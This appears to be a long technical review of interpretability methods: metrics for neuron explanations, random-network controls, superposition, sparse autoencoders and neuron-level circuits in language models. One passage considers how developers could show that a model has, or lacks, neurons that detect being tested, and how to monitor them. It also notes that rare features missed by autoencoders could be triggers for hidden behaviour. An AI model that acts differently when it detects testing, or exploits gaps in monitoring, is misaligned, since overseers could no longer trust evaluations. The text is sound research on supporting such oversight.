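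Some directions did have a stable meaning. The team checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron–word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9 percent across all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce.

The proposed remedy is to test every explanation on several datasets. If the patterns differ from one dataset to another, all of them may be true of the neuron, and each label is then incomplete rather than false. But an auditor who has read only one of those labels is missing most of what the neuron does. A later section discusses a similar objection that critics have raised to the text used to generate Goodfire's recent neuron descriptions.

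### Labels that cover too much

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* gave its best labels scores of 0.8 or more. Later in 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 of those labels more strictly. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fitted the label.

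The neurons fired on 64 percent of the text that matched their labels (the precision), and the labels covered 50 percent of the text on which the neurons fired (the recall). One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Among these 300 labels, those that OpenAI's method scored higher were no more accurate, although the scores all fell in a narrow range. The researchers counted any activation above zero as firing. This probably lowered the measured recall, because weak positive activations are common, but it cannot have lowered the precision.

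A label can be half wrong and still score perfectly. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI scored labels on five top excerpts, where the neuron fired most strongly, and five random ones. The top excerpts all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is about half a percent, so the error almost never affects the score.

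*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* used this problem to test the metrics themselves. The researchers took correct labels for neurons and either removed half of the cases a label covered, which made it too narrow, or added an equal number of random false cases, which made it too broad. A usable metric should give the altered label a lower score. The table shows what happens for an invented neuron that fires on 100 tokens in a million.

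| Label | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Covers half of the 100 tokens | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Covers all 100 and 100 others | 1 | 0.5 | 0.99995 | 0.71 |

Recall doesn't penalise the broad label, and precision doesn't penalise the narrow one. Balanced accuracy, the measure behind EleutherAI's detection score, barely falls for the broad label, because its 100 errors are a tiny share of a million inactive tokens. Correlation falls for both labels.

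The researchers tested 18 metrics on image and language models. A metric passed if damaging the label lowered its score noticeably for more than 90 percent of neurons in every version of the test. Only five passed, including correlation and F1, which combines precision and recall. But correlation passed only when the test inputs were an ordinary random sample. On a top-and-random sample like OpenAI's, the false cases lowered the score for only 60 percent of real neurons. Correlation also ranked correct labels above incorrect ones more reliably with ordinary sampling, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

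Balanced accuracy also failed, because the score fell for only 54 percent of neurons after the researchers added false cases. EleutherAI's detection score, which relies on random inactive passages, probably has the same weakness.

A better metric can't fix a vague label. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's labels contain the words "related to". If a neuron's label is "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether the neuron should fire on "lasagne", so two careful testers could report different precision for the same label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* suggests writing explanations in something more exact, such as a programming language. This would remove the ambiguity but make the explanations harder to read.

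### How much evidence a score needs

Ordinary random sampling removes the bias toward top activations, but most of the sampled inputs are then uninformative, which is expensive if people do the checking. Crowdsourced studies have usually shown raters only a neuron's top inputs, which in effect measures recall on those inputs. Oikarinen and Weng found that in one image network, such inputs accounted for an average of 0.258 percent of a neuron's effect.

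In *Beyond Top Activations* (CVPR 2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues made it affordable for people to judge an explanation across a neuron's whole range of activations. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), gives the details. Having three people label every image in the dataset would have cost about $600 per explanation. The raters were also wrong about 13 percent of the time. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a rater with that error rate will wrongly report it about 130 times for every real case.

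To reduce the cost, the team mainly shows raters the images that should affect the correlation most, judging by the neuron's activation and a cheap model's guess about whether the concept is present. It then gives these images less weight so that oversampling them doesn't distort the estimate. To handle rater errors, the team combines the votes using Bayes' rule. If a concept has a prior probability of 1 percent and two out of three raters see it, a majority vote would record it as present, but Bayes' rule gives it a probability of only about 6 percent. Even if all three raters see it, the probability is about 75 percent. The two techniques cut the cost of an evaluation by a factor of about 40.

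The team then compared several methods of explaining neurons in image networks. The best method describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts "dog" to two parts "cat". Some of the team had developed that method, but the raters' judgements are still better evidence than another automatic score.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a measured score can be from the true one. If the method picks the best label from a list of C candidates after testing them on n random inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate's measured accuracy is within

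r = √( ln(2C/δ) / (2n) )

of its true accuracy. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023, which seems reassuring.

But accuracy fails the sanity checks, since a label can be right on nearly every input by predicting that a rarely firing neuron is off. One metric that passes is intersection over union, the number of inputs where the neuron fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. Only inputs in the second group count toward n. If they make up one in a thousand, 10,000 inputs count as 10, and r rises to about 0.73. Scores run from 0 to 1, so this guarantee is almost useless. Bringing r back to 0.023 would take ten million inputs. Testing a label therefore takes the most text when the neuron fires only under some rare condition, and auditors most want to find neurons of this kind.

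The same paper tests how much a label depends on the particular sample by redrawing the test inputs 100 times from the original set, with repeats allowed, and rerunning the labelling method each time. It then collects the most frequent labels that together account for at least 95 of the runs. The label is stable if this set contains only one concept, but the top label is unreliable if the set contains eight.

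Yan and colleagues prove that the set contains the right concept with at least a certain probability, assuming that the right concept is on the candidate list and beats the other candidates by some margin. The test inputs must also be a random sample of the kind of input the claim is about, so the guarantees would not cover a label for neuron 221 that was based on Quora text and then applied to Wikipedia. Their experiments on real networks used image models.

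### Whether the model uses what the label describes

A neuron's label can be accurate even if the neuron's activity has no effect on the model's output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested for such an effect by swapping activations between texts. For example, the model processes "The year after 2023 is", but some of its neurons are given the activations they had on "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses those neurons to represent the year, it should now output 2001.

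The researchers built tasks like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which account for about 27 percent of OpenAI's labels. They swapped groups of neurons, starting with those whose labels for the concept had the highest scores. On most tasks, this changed the answer about as often as swapping random neurons, with numbers as the exception. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the concept in the test sentences worked much better. So the model had neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels were little help in finding them. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

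This last result is hard to interpret because a network can do the same job in several places at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two units each copy the same input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Ablating one unit changes nothing because the other is enough, so a researcher who ablates them one at a time could conclude that neither matters. Forcing one unit on while the input is off reveals its role by changing the output. Swapping activations can work in the same way, so it is a better test than ablation. But if a neuron is one of many that each push slightly toward the same word, swapping its activation alone may not change the model's answer. Measuring the change in the word's probability would be a more sensitive test.

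These early results are for GPT-2 XL and come from labels that described only when a neuron fires. Descriptions of a neuron's effect on the output, which a later section covers, should have a better chance of doing well on this test.

### Functions with known answers

Most neurons have no known correct description to check an explanation against. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by creating more than 2,000 small functions whose behavior was known, then asking language models to work out what each one did from its inputs and outputs. Many of the functions did arithmetic or edited strings of letters. The ones most like neurons took a word and returned a number between 0 and 1 for how closely it related to a hidden subject, such as road transport. Some of these responded to either of two unrelated subjects, to imitate polysemantic neurons. Other functions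 had a planted exception, such as one that returned a country's capital unless the country was in South America.

GPT-4, working as an agent, could run each function on any inputs it chose. The road transport function returned 0.98 for "car" and nearly 0 for "boat", and GPT-4 correctly concluded that the function responded to ground vehicles. But even this agent, the best of those tested, failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately.

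Many of the failures came from the inputs the agent chose to test. It tended to begin with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to spiders. On functions with a hidden subject, it succeeded 56 percent of the time when it chose all its own inputs, and 89 percent when it started from a list that included two relevant words. The agents could also describe a function's overall behaviour correctly but miss the exception, which would be a serious failure in a safety audit.

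The grading was lenient for descriptions in words. A language model only had to use the description to pick the matching example out of three, so a vague description could pass. GPT-4's success rate on string functions was 82 percent by this standard, but 23 percent when it had to write code that reproduced the function exactly.

Today's agents would presumably do much better on FIND than GPT-4 did in 2023. But people designed every function in FIND from a short description, and some neurons may not have one, so success on FIND can't show that all neurons are explainable. Unlike scores on real neurons, scores on FIND can show how often an explainer misses a description that exists.

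### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis, which was standard at the time, found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because they had made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes checking interpretability methods in a similar way, by running the whole procedure on a neural network with random weights and seeing whether it still produces explanations.

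Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for sparse autoencoders. They took the Pythia models, open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They then trained autoencoders on the activations, had a language model explain the features, and scored the explanations with EleutherAI's fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

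The features of a random network can be easy to explain because text has a lot of structure before any model processes it. Each word appears in only a small fraction of sentences. A random network still gives the same token the same starting vector every time, and its layers may preserve much of the difference between tokens' vectors. An autoencoder can then find a feature that fires on the word "Tuesday", and an explainer will describe it correctly. When Heap and colleagues replaced the starting vectors with fresh noise at every occurrence of a token, the scores fell nearly to chance.

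The explanation "fires on Tuesday" is true of the random network, but it doesn't describe anything learned, because the network was never trained. The scores also didn't reflect a difference between the trained and random models' features. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, while the random models' features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

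The scores of trained and random networks did not overlap in every model. In the smallest Pythia models, trained networks scored clearly higher, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones. The experiment also tested autoencoder features, not neurons. Neurons in a random network may respond to unrelated tokens, so their explanations might score much lower.

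A proper control repeats every step on the random network, using the same text, explainer, prompt and scoring method. Several random networks are better than one, because they allow a simple significance test:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of random networks)

If the real model beats all 20 random ones, p = 1/21, just under 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports such a test on BERT with 100 random copies. Simple classifiers reading the trained model's activations told positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than classifiers reading the random copies at any layer. For identifying parts of speech, the trained model's activations gave significantly better results only at the middle layers. The other layers also contain information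 about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the individual words.

The choice of control also depends on the claim. Randomising everything tests whether the method's results depend on training. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising the layers tests whether those layers add anything. For a claim about neurons, the comparison should include random directions in the same trained layer, since in BERT these looked as meaningful as the neurons did. Giving each neuron another neuron's explanation takes even less work and tests whether the explanations are specific to their neurons. OpenAI's best explanations had an average F1 of 0.56 on this check, against 0 for the mismatched pairs.

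### What a safety argument would need

Suppose a developer argues that a model has no neurons that detect when someone is testing it, because none of the explanations mention such detection. The explanations could have left out some of the neurons' activity, so recall is the most important measure. OpenAI's best labels had a recall of 50 percent, which is too low to support the argument. The developer would have to measure recall across the whole range of activations, on text from several sources that include real test transcripts, with enough active examples to keep the margin of error small. The developer would also have to test the explainer on functions with planted rare exceptions, as in FIND, and report how many exceptions it missed.

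If the developer has instead found such a neuron and plans to monitor it or switch it off, precision matters as much as recall. The neuron must fire on nearly all test transcripts, or the monitor will miss some tests. It must also not fire on text that merely resembles a test, such as ordinary conversations about exams, or the monitor will raise false alarms. Swapping its activation between test and non-test transcripts must also change the model's behaviour in the way the explanation predicts, or switching the neuron off may achieve nothing.

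Both arguments depend on a metric that penalises labels for being too broad as well as too narrow, and on explanations of trained models scoring clearly higher than explanations of random networks. If the method scores just as well on a network that has learned nothing, a high score is no evidence that the method would detect something dangerous a real model had learned.

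## The argument that neurons are the wrong thing to explain

Most of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL scored poorly, and labels written by people scored hardly better. Better explainers might fix this, but many researchers had already concluded that most neurons have no good description, because networks don't store concepts one per neuron. Shone and Dunlap observe that few of today's interpretability tools work with neurons. Most use learned features or directions in the residual stream.

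The argument behind this shift has four steps:

1. A language model needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons.
2. It makes room through superposition, so each concept's direction runs across many neurons and overlaps with others.
3. Each neuron therefore takes part in several unrelated concepts.
4. Describing neurons one at a time therefore cannot explain the model.

### The evidence from 2020 to 2023

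The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues also described a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they introduced superposition to explain it. Cammarata now argues that this was a misreading. The cat-and-car neuron is easy to label "cat faces or car fronts", but its output is a large number in either case, so a neuron in the next layer can't use that number alone to distinguish them.

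For language models, the most discouraging result came from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023. A rater scored neurons for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. According to Cammarata, this meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron did. The rater was evidently stricter than the annotators in the BERT study, who saw patterns even in most random directions. But a one-layer model has very few neurons, so it should have more need than a large model to use each one for several purposes.

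The evidence from larger models was more mixed. Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to detect more than 100 properties of text from the activations of a few neurons, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, a typical neuron fired on many unrelated phrases, and the model represented a compound such as "social security" through a combination of several such neurons. In middle layers, single neurons seemed dedicated to broader properties, such as whether the text is Python code. Weight statistics suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers used much more superposition than the rest. This was evidence, as early as 2023, that the third step of the argument held for some layers better than others, although the team cautioned that it could not prove any neuron monosemantic.

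### Three concepts in two neurons

The smallest useful case of superposition has three concepts, A, B and C, and two neurons. Draw the two activations as the axes of a plane, and give each concept an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a concept is present, the network adds that concept's arrow to the activations. To check for a concept, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with the concept's arrow. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the other two it is −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. A ReLU then sets negative results to zero.

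| Concepts present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one concept is present, its reading is correct. When two are present, each reads at half its true value, and when all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. Researchers call these errors interference.

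Whether the arrangement is worth it depends on how often concepts occur together. Suppose each one is present independently with probability p, and all three matter equally. The squared error is 0.5 when two are present and 3 when all three are, so on average it is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p²(1 + p)

The alternative is to give A and B a neuron each, drop C, and always guess C's average value, p. The average error is then p(1 − p). Sharing has the same average error at p = 1/3 and a smaller one when p is lower. At p = 0.01, its error is about 65 times smaller.

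Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training finds such arrangements by itself. Their network compresses a list of feature values x into fewer numbers and tries to recover it:

h = Wx  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's arrow, and b is a learned offset that can remove small amounts of interference. In the artificial training data, a feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The training loss gives more weight to errors on important features. In one experiment the network had 20 features and five hidden numbers. When features were nearly always active, it kept the five most important and ignored the rest. As features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions and then in more complicated shapes. A version without the ReLU never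 stored more than five, however rare the features were.

Elhage and colleagues had built the network, so they knew its features, whereas nobody knows a language model's features. They wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their result makes the second step of the argument plausible because it shows that ordinary training can produce superposition when there are too many features and most are rare.

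Real models would also have plenty of room. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) is about how many neurons are needed to store m features when at most k are active at once, and it distinguishes two versions of the question. Features are linearly represented if the activations are a sum of the active features' arrows. They are linearly accessible if a dot product can also recover each one. With the three arrows, A plus B gives the point (0.5, 0.87), and no other combination of one or two concepts lands there, so the activations determine which concepts are present and how strongly. But no dot product can read A as 1 whenever A is present. The result would have to be the same for A alone, A with B, and A with C, so the vector used to read A would need a dot product of 0 with both B and C. In a plane, only the zero vector meets that condition, and its dot product with A is also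 0.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves bounds on how many neurons a layer needs to keep m features linearly accessible when at most k are active at once. The number of neurons must grow at least as fast as (k² / log k) × log(m/k), and a number proportional to k² log m is enough. If k stays at 10, going from a million features to a trillion only doubles the second expression, while doubling k quadruples it. A layer could therefore store far more concepts than it has neurons, provided few are active on any one token. The theorem doesn't show that trained models do this.

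The two-neuron example also shows that the last step of the argument is too strong as stated. A correct label for the first neuron is "positive for A, negative for B or C", and for the second, "positive for B, negative for C". Both are short, and with the arrows written out in full, an auditor can learn everything from them. In a real layer the labels would be much longer. One feature that Bricken and colleagues found had coefficients of at least 0.1 on 27 of the 512 neurons. If all 4,096 features in the dictionary they studied most closely were spread across that many neurons, each neuron would have coefficients that large for about 216 features. A label with 216 entries could be correct, but a reader would still need the other neurons' activations to know which entry applied.

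### Replacing neurons with learned features

If concepts are directions, the natural response is to find the directions and describe them instead. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this. It takes a layer's activations x and computes a strength for each feature in a dictionary, usually one with many more features than the layer has neurons:

fᵢ = ReLU( Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ )ᵢ

It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

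x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts the matrix Wₑ, the offsets b and bₑ and the directions dᵢ to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without it, the correct reconstruction would score no better than other exact ones. The three arrows above sum to zero, so A's arrow can be rebuilt exactly as either A or 2A + B + C. The penalty is λ for A, the correct version, and 4λ for 2A + B + C. Each direction must have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by making its directions long and its strengths tiny.

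The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is present. If only A is present, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the autoencoder would give A a value of 0.95 instead of 1. Later designs such as TopK avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token.

Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. The feature spread over 27 neurons responded to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Because the autoencoder was trained only on activations,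 not on the model's output, this is good evidence that the model used the feature. A second model trained from a different random start had a nearly identical feature, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

Someone labelling the neurons would have missed the Arabic feature. The researchers searched the 20 strongest examples of every neuron for Arabic and found only one example, for one neuron. The neuron whose activations best matched the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers suggest that languages suit superposition because a text is rarely in two at once, so interference between them seldom matters. "Non-English text" would be a poor label for an auditor who needed to know how the model handles Arabic, though a critic could reply that it is a good label for the neuron and that these concepts are hardly unrelated.

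The Arabic feature is also a hand-picked success, chosen because a simple program can recognise Arabic script. A clear label doesn't show that the model learned the feature, because autoencoders also find explainable features in networks with random weights.

### Whether features make a complete explanation easier

The most obvious drawback of switching to features is that there are more of them. Bricken and colleagues' model had 512 neurons, and their largest dictionary had 256 times as many features. A single feature also doesn't always cover a whole concept. For example, the main Arabic feature doesn't activate on the prefix "al-" ("the"), which activates a different Arabic feature. The researchers looked for a measure of dictionary quality and found none that satisfied them, so nobody can say when a dictionary is complete. They relied partly on inspecting features by eye instead.

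The larger problem is that the reconstruction leaves out part of the activations. Researchers measure the effect by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's version and checking how much worse the model predicts text. Papers often report the result as "loss recovered", where 100 percent means no damage and 0 percent means as much damage as setting the activations to zero. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 2.5 with the autoencoder inserted, and would be 12 with the activations zeroed. The autoencoder has recovered 95 percent of the loss, but the score is this high only because zeroing the whole residual stream at a layer does so much damage.

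Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed a more telling measure, the amount of compute needed to train an ordinary model that is as bad as the damaged one. Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so a small rise in loss can be equivalent to losing most of the training compute. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually left a model performing like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best case Bushnaq knew of was OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4, which had 16 million features and reduced the equivalent compute to about a tenth. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) gives the same figure. These estimates are for an autoencoder at a single layer. Tracing a circuit through several layers would require several autoencoders, and their errors could add up.

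The conversion to compute is rough, and Bushnaq found it hard to make for most published autoencoders. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that finding the right scaling curve is difficult and that autoencoders might be useful despite the loss. Leo Gao, who led the work on the GPT-4 autoencoder, basically agreed with Bushnaq and called the "loss recovered" numbers misleadingly big. But Gao also wanted to judge autoencoders by whether people can state necessary and sufficient conditions for a feature to be active. Progress would then mean improving either reconstruction or explainability without making the other worse.

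Gao's second measure is reasonable for a research tool, but the first limits how complete an explanation can be, because even perfect labels for every feature would describe only what the autoencoder reconstructs. If the reconstruction performs like a model trained with a tenth of the compute, it may be missing whatever the original model learned from the other nine tenths. An auditor would especially want to see what is missing, since advanced and unusual abilities probably appear late in training.

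Larger dictionaries reduce the error but may never remove it. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the best fit to measured errors is a power law plus a constant. In symbols, with n features,

error ≈ c + a × n^(−b)

and as n grows, the error approaches c instead of zero. The constant could be noise that the model doesn't use, or structure that no list of single directions can capture. The curve alone can't tell these apart.

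A dictionary can also miss a concept simply because it is rare. Adding a feature lowers the average error roughly in proportion to how often the feature is active. A feature for a concept that appears on one token in ten million therefore lowers the error about a thousandth as much as one for an equally strong concept that appears on one in ten thousand. With limited room, the autoencoder will drop the rare concept first, and that concept could be the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

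Even a perfect dictionary of features wouldn't show clearly how they affect each other. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that features in one layer reach later layers only through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. Two unrelated features can therefore have a large weight between them because their directions overlap. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic had found many such connections that went unused across millions of tokens. Anyone reading the weights would have to separate these accidental connections from the ones that have an effect.

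Some researchers doubt that directions correspond to concepts. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made a model perform four different tasks depending on how strongly he added it. He also trained two vectors that each produced their own task when added alone but an unrelated third task when added together. If a direction's meaning can change with its strength, one label per feature isn't enough. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they may be nothing like the ones a model normally uses. He replies that nobody has said precisely what would make a vector natural, and he allows that some directions may behave linearly. His examples are also a problem for neuron labels, since a neuron adds one fixed vector at varying strength.

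Neurons do have one advantage over any dictionary: as Bushnaq notes, anyone who wants perfect reconstruction can use the network's own units. The neurons leave out nothing that the MLP does, even if their labels are wrong or hard to use.

### Whether superposition reaches the neurons

The argument against neurons moves from "the model overlaps its concepts" to "the neurons mix them". Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, challenges this step. On her view, well-trained models that are short of capacity do store extra features in almost perpendicular directions, but they do so in the residual stream and not in the MLP neurons. (A model with capacity to spare would have no reason to do it anywhere.)

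Elhage and colleagues' basic toy model is compatible with this. It applies no activation function to its hidden numbers, h = Wx, so they resemble a slice of the residual stream more than a layer of MLP neurons. The model applies a ReLU afterwards, when it reads the features out. By this analogy, the residual stream holds the overlapping feature directions, and the neurons reduce the interference between them.

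Linsefors gives four reasons:

- **Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.** This is a theoretical argument, informed by her work on toy models. In a space with d dimensions, two random arrows of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/√d. GPT-2 XL's stream has 1,600 dimensions, so with 100 features active, the noise in each reading is around √(100/1600) = 0.25, against a signal of 1. A neuron's activation function can filter out much of this. If the neurons overlapped their results as well, the model would have to disentangle them on the way back to the stream, where there is no activation function to remove the new noise.
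- **The residual stream needs compression much more.** This too is theoretical, although it starts from a plain fact about the architecture. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each layer but only 1,600 dimensions in its stream, and the stream has to carry the output of all 307,200 neurons. That is 192 output vectors for every dimension, so they have to overlap.
- **Correcting the errors is probably not worth the cost.** A model could use extra neurons to clean up the interference, but it would then have fewer left for everything else. This is a theoretical judgement about costs, and Linsefors hedges it with "probably".
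- **Goodfire's VPD method finds fewer working parts than neurons.** VPD breaks a model's weights into subcomponents, and the number it found in use in the MLPs was smaller than the number of MLP neurons. This is the only empirical reason of the four. If the MLPs were computing many more things than they have neurons, one would expect the opposite. But a method that overlooked rarely used parts would also return a low count.

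A toy model seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, which would have been further evidence that a network can compute more functions than it has neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the apparent gain to a flaw in the set-up. The model's noisy residual stream mixed the inputs together, and this mixing also affected the answers the model was trained to produce. When the researchers removed the mixing, the advantage vanished. This finding removes one example but doesn't show that such computation is impossible. Elhage and colleagues did get small networks to compute absolute values in superposition.

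The evidence from trained language models is less favourable to Linsefors. Gurnee and colleagues studied early-layer neurons that each fire on many unrelated phrases and identify "social security" only in combination, which looks very much like superposition in MLP neurons. Turner and colleagues, writing three months before Linsefors, take it for granted that neurons are polysemantic. Models also seem to store more facts than they have neurons, which is hard to explain if each neuron does one thing. Combinations could account for some of this, since 1,000 neurons form nearly 500,000 pairs. For example, one neuron might respond to "Michael" and another to "Jordan", each nudging the model toward several sports, with basketball the only one they share. Each neuron would then have a simple description, but neither would store the fact on its own.

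If Linsefors is right, the second step of the argument fails for MLP neurons, but the neurons might still mix unrelated concepts. Polysemanticity and superposition are different, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses.

Bricken and colleagues show how a neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. Their example is a model with one neuron that can only be on or off. Each piece of text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each feature determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron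 that mixes two features, however unrelated they are.

Bricken and colleagues found the same problem when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable. They concluded that changing the architecture could not make language models fully monosemantic. But in these models, the one active neuron has to carry all the information about the next token. In an ordinary model thousands of neurons act together, so one neuron can fire only for A while others represent B.

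## The argument that most neurons can be explained after all

Neurons in an ordinary model can mix unrelated concepts, but they don't have to. In 2026, teams at Goodfire, Anthropic and the research lab Transluce used different methods to measure how much mixing occurs, and all of them ended up more optimistic about explaining neurons than most of the field had been since 2020.

### Circuits made of neurons

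Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford University, wanted units they could use to trace how a model reaches an answer. Most researchers had used sparse autoencoder features for this and treated neurons as a weak baseline. But the baseline in those comparisons was the MLP's output, where each coordinate combines the activations of all the layer's hidden units. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model the team studied, each coordinate is a weighted sum of 14,336 activations, so even if every hidden unit had its own role, the coordinates would not show it.

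The team tested hidden units on subject–verb agreement. The sentences range from "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is", to "The athlete that the managers like", where a plural noun stands between the subject and its verb. Each sentence has a twin that calls for the other form of the verb. The researchers used 300 pairs to choose neurons and 40 other pairs to test the choice. They estimated each neuron's contribution to the right answer as

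contribution = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

Here v(x) is the neuron's activation on the sentence, v(x′) is its activation on the twin, and m is how much higher the model scores the right verb than the wrong one. If a neuron's activation is 5 on "The parents" and 2 on "The parent", and each extra unit of activation adds 0.1 to the preference for "are", the neuron's contribution is (5 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.3. The team froze the network's nonlinear factors at the values they take on that sentence, which makes the rest of the computation linear, so a single pass gives this slope for every neuron. This is an approximation, so they then checked the chosen neurons by ablation in the original model.

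They measured faithfulness, in the sense introduced earlier, as

faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means the model with every unit ablated. If the whole model prefers "are" by 4.0, the fully ablated model by 0.2 and the circuit alone by 3.8, faithfulness is 3.6/3.8, or about 0.95. Completeness is the same fraction for the model with only the circuit ablated, so there a good score is close to 0.

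About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, and roughly 100 were enough to control its choice of verb. Circuits made of autoencoder features had to be about as large, even though the test let them include their reconstruction error as an extra unit. Switching from output coordinates to hidden units had by itself made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller.

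These scores don't depend on whether anyone can say what the 200 neurons do. A small circuit can also be complicated. When the researchers removed connections as well as neurons, they kept about 100,000 connections to get faithfulness above 80 percent. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

To see whether the neurons in a circuit make sense, the team gave the chat version of the same model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, an automatic search found 257 neurons with large contributions, and the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into groups they named capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling the activations of any group except the state group changed the model's top answer in a way that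 fitted the group's name. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. Scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could change the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. In the earlier swapping experiments on GPT-2 XL, no single neuron had made such a difference on any task.

But the 23 neurons are only 9 percent of the 257, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. The example shows that a circuit can contain neurons whose descriptions match their effects, but not how common such neurons are. Even among the 23, one of the "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'", and one of the Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston.

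### How a neuron acquires several triggers

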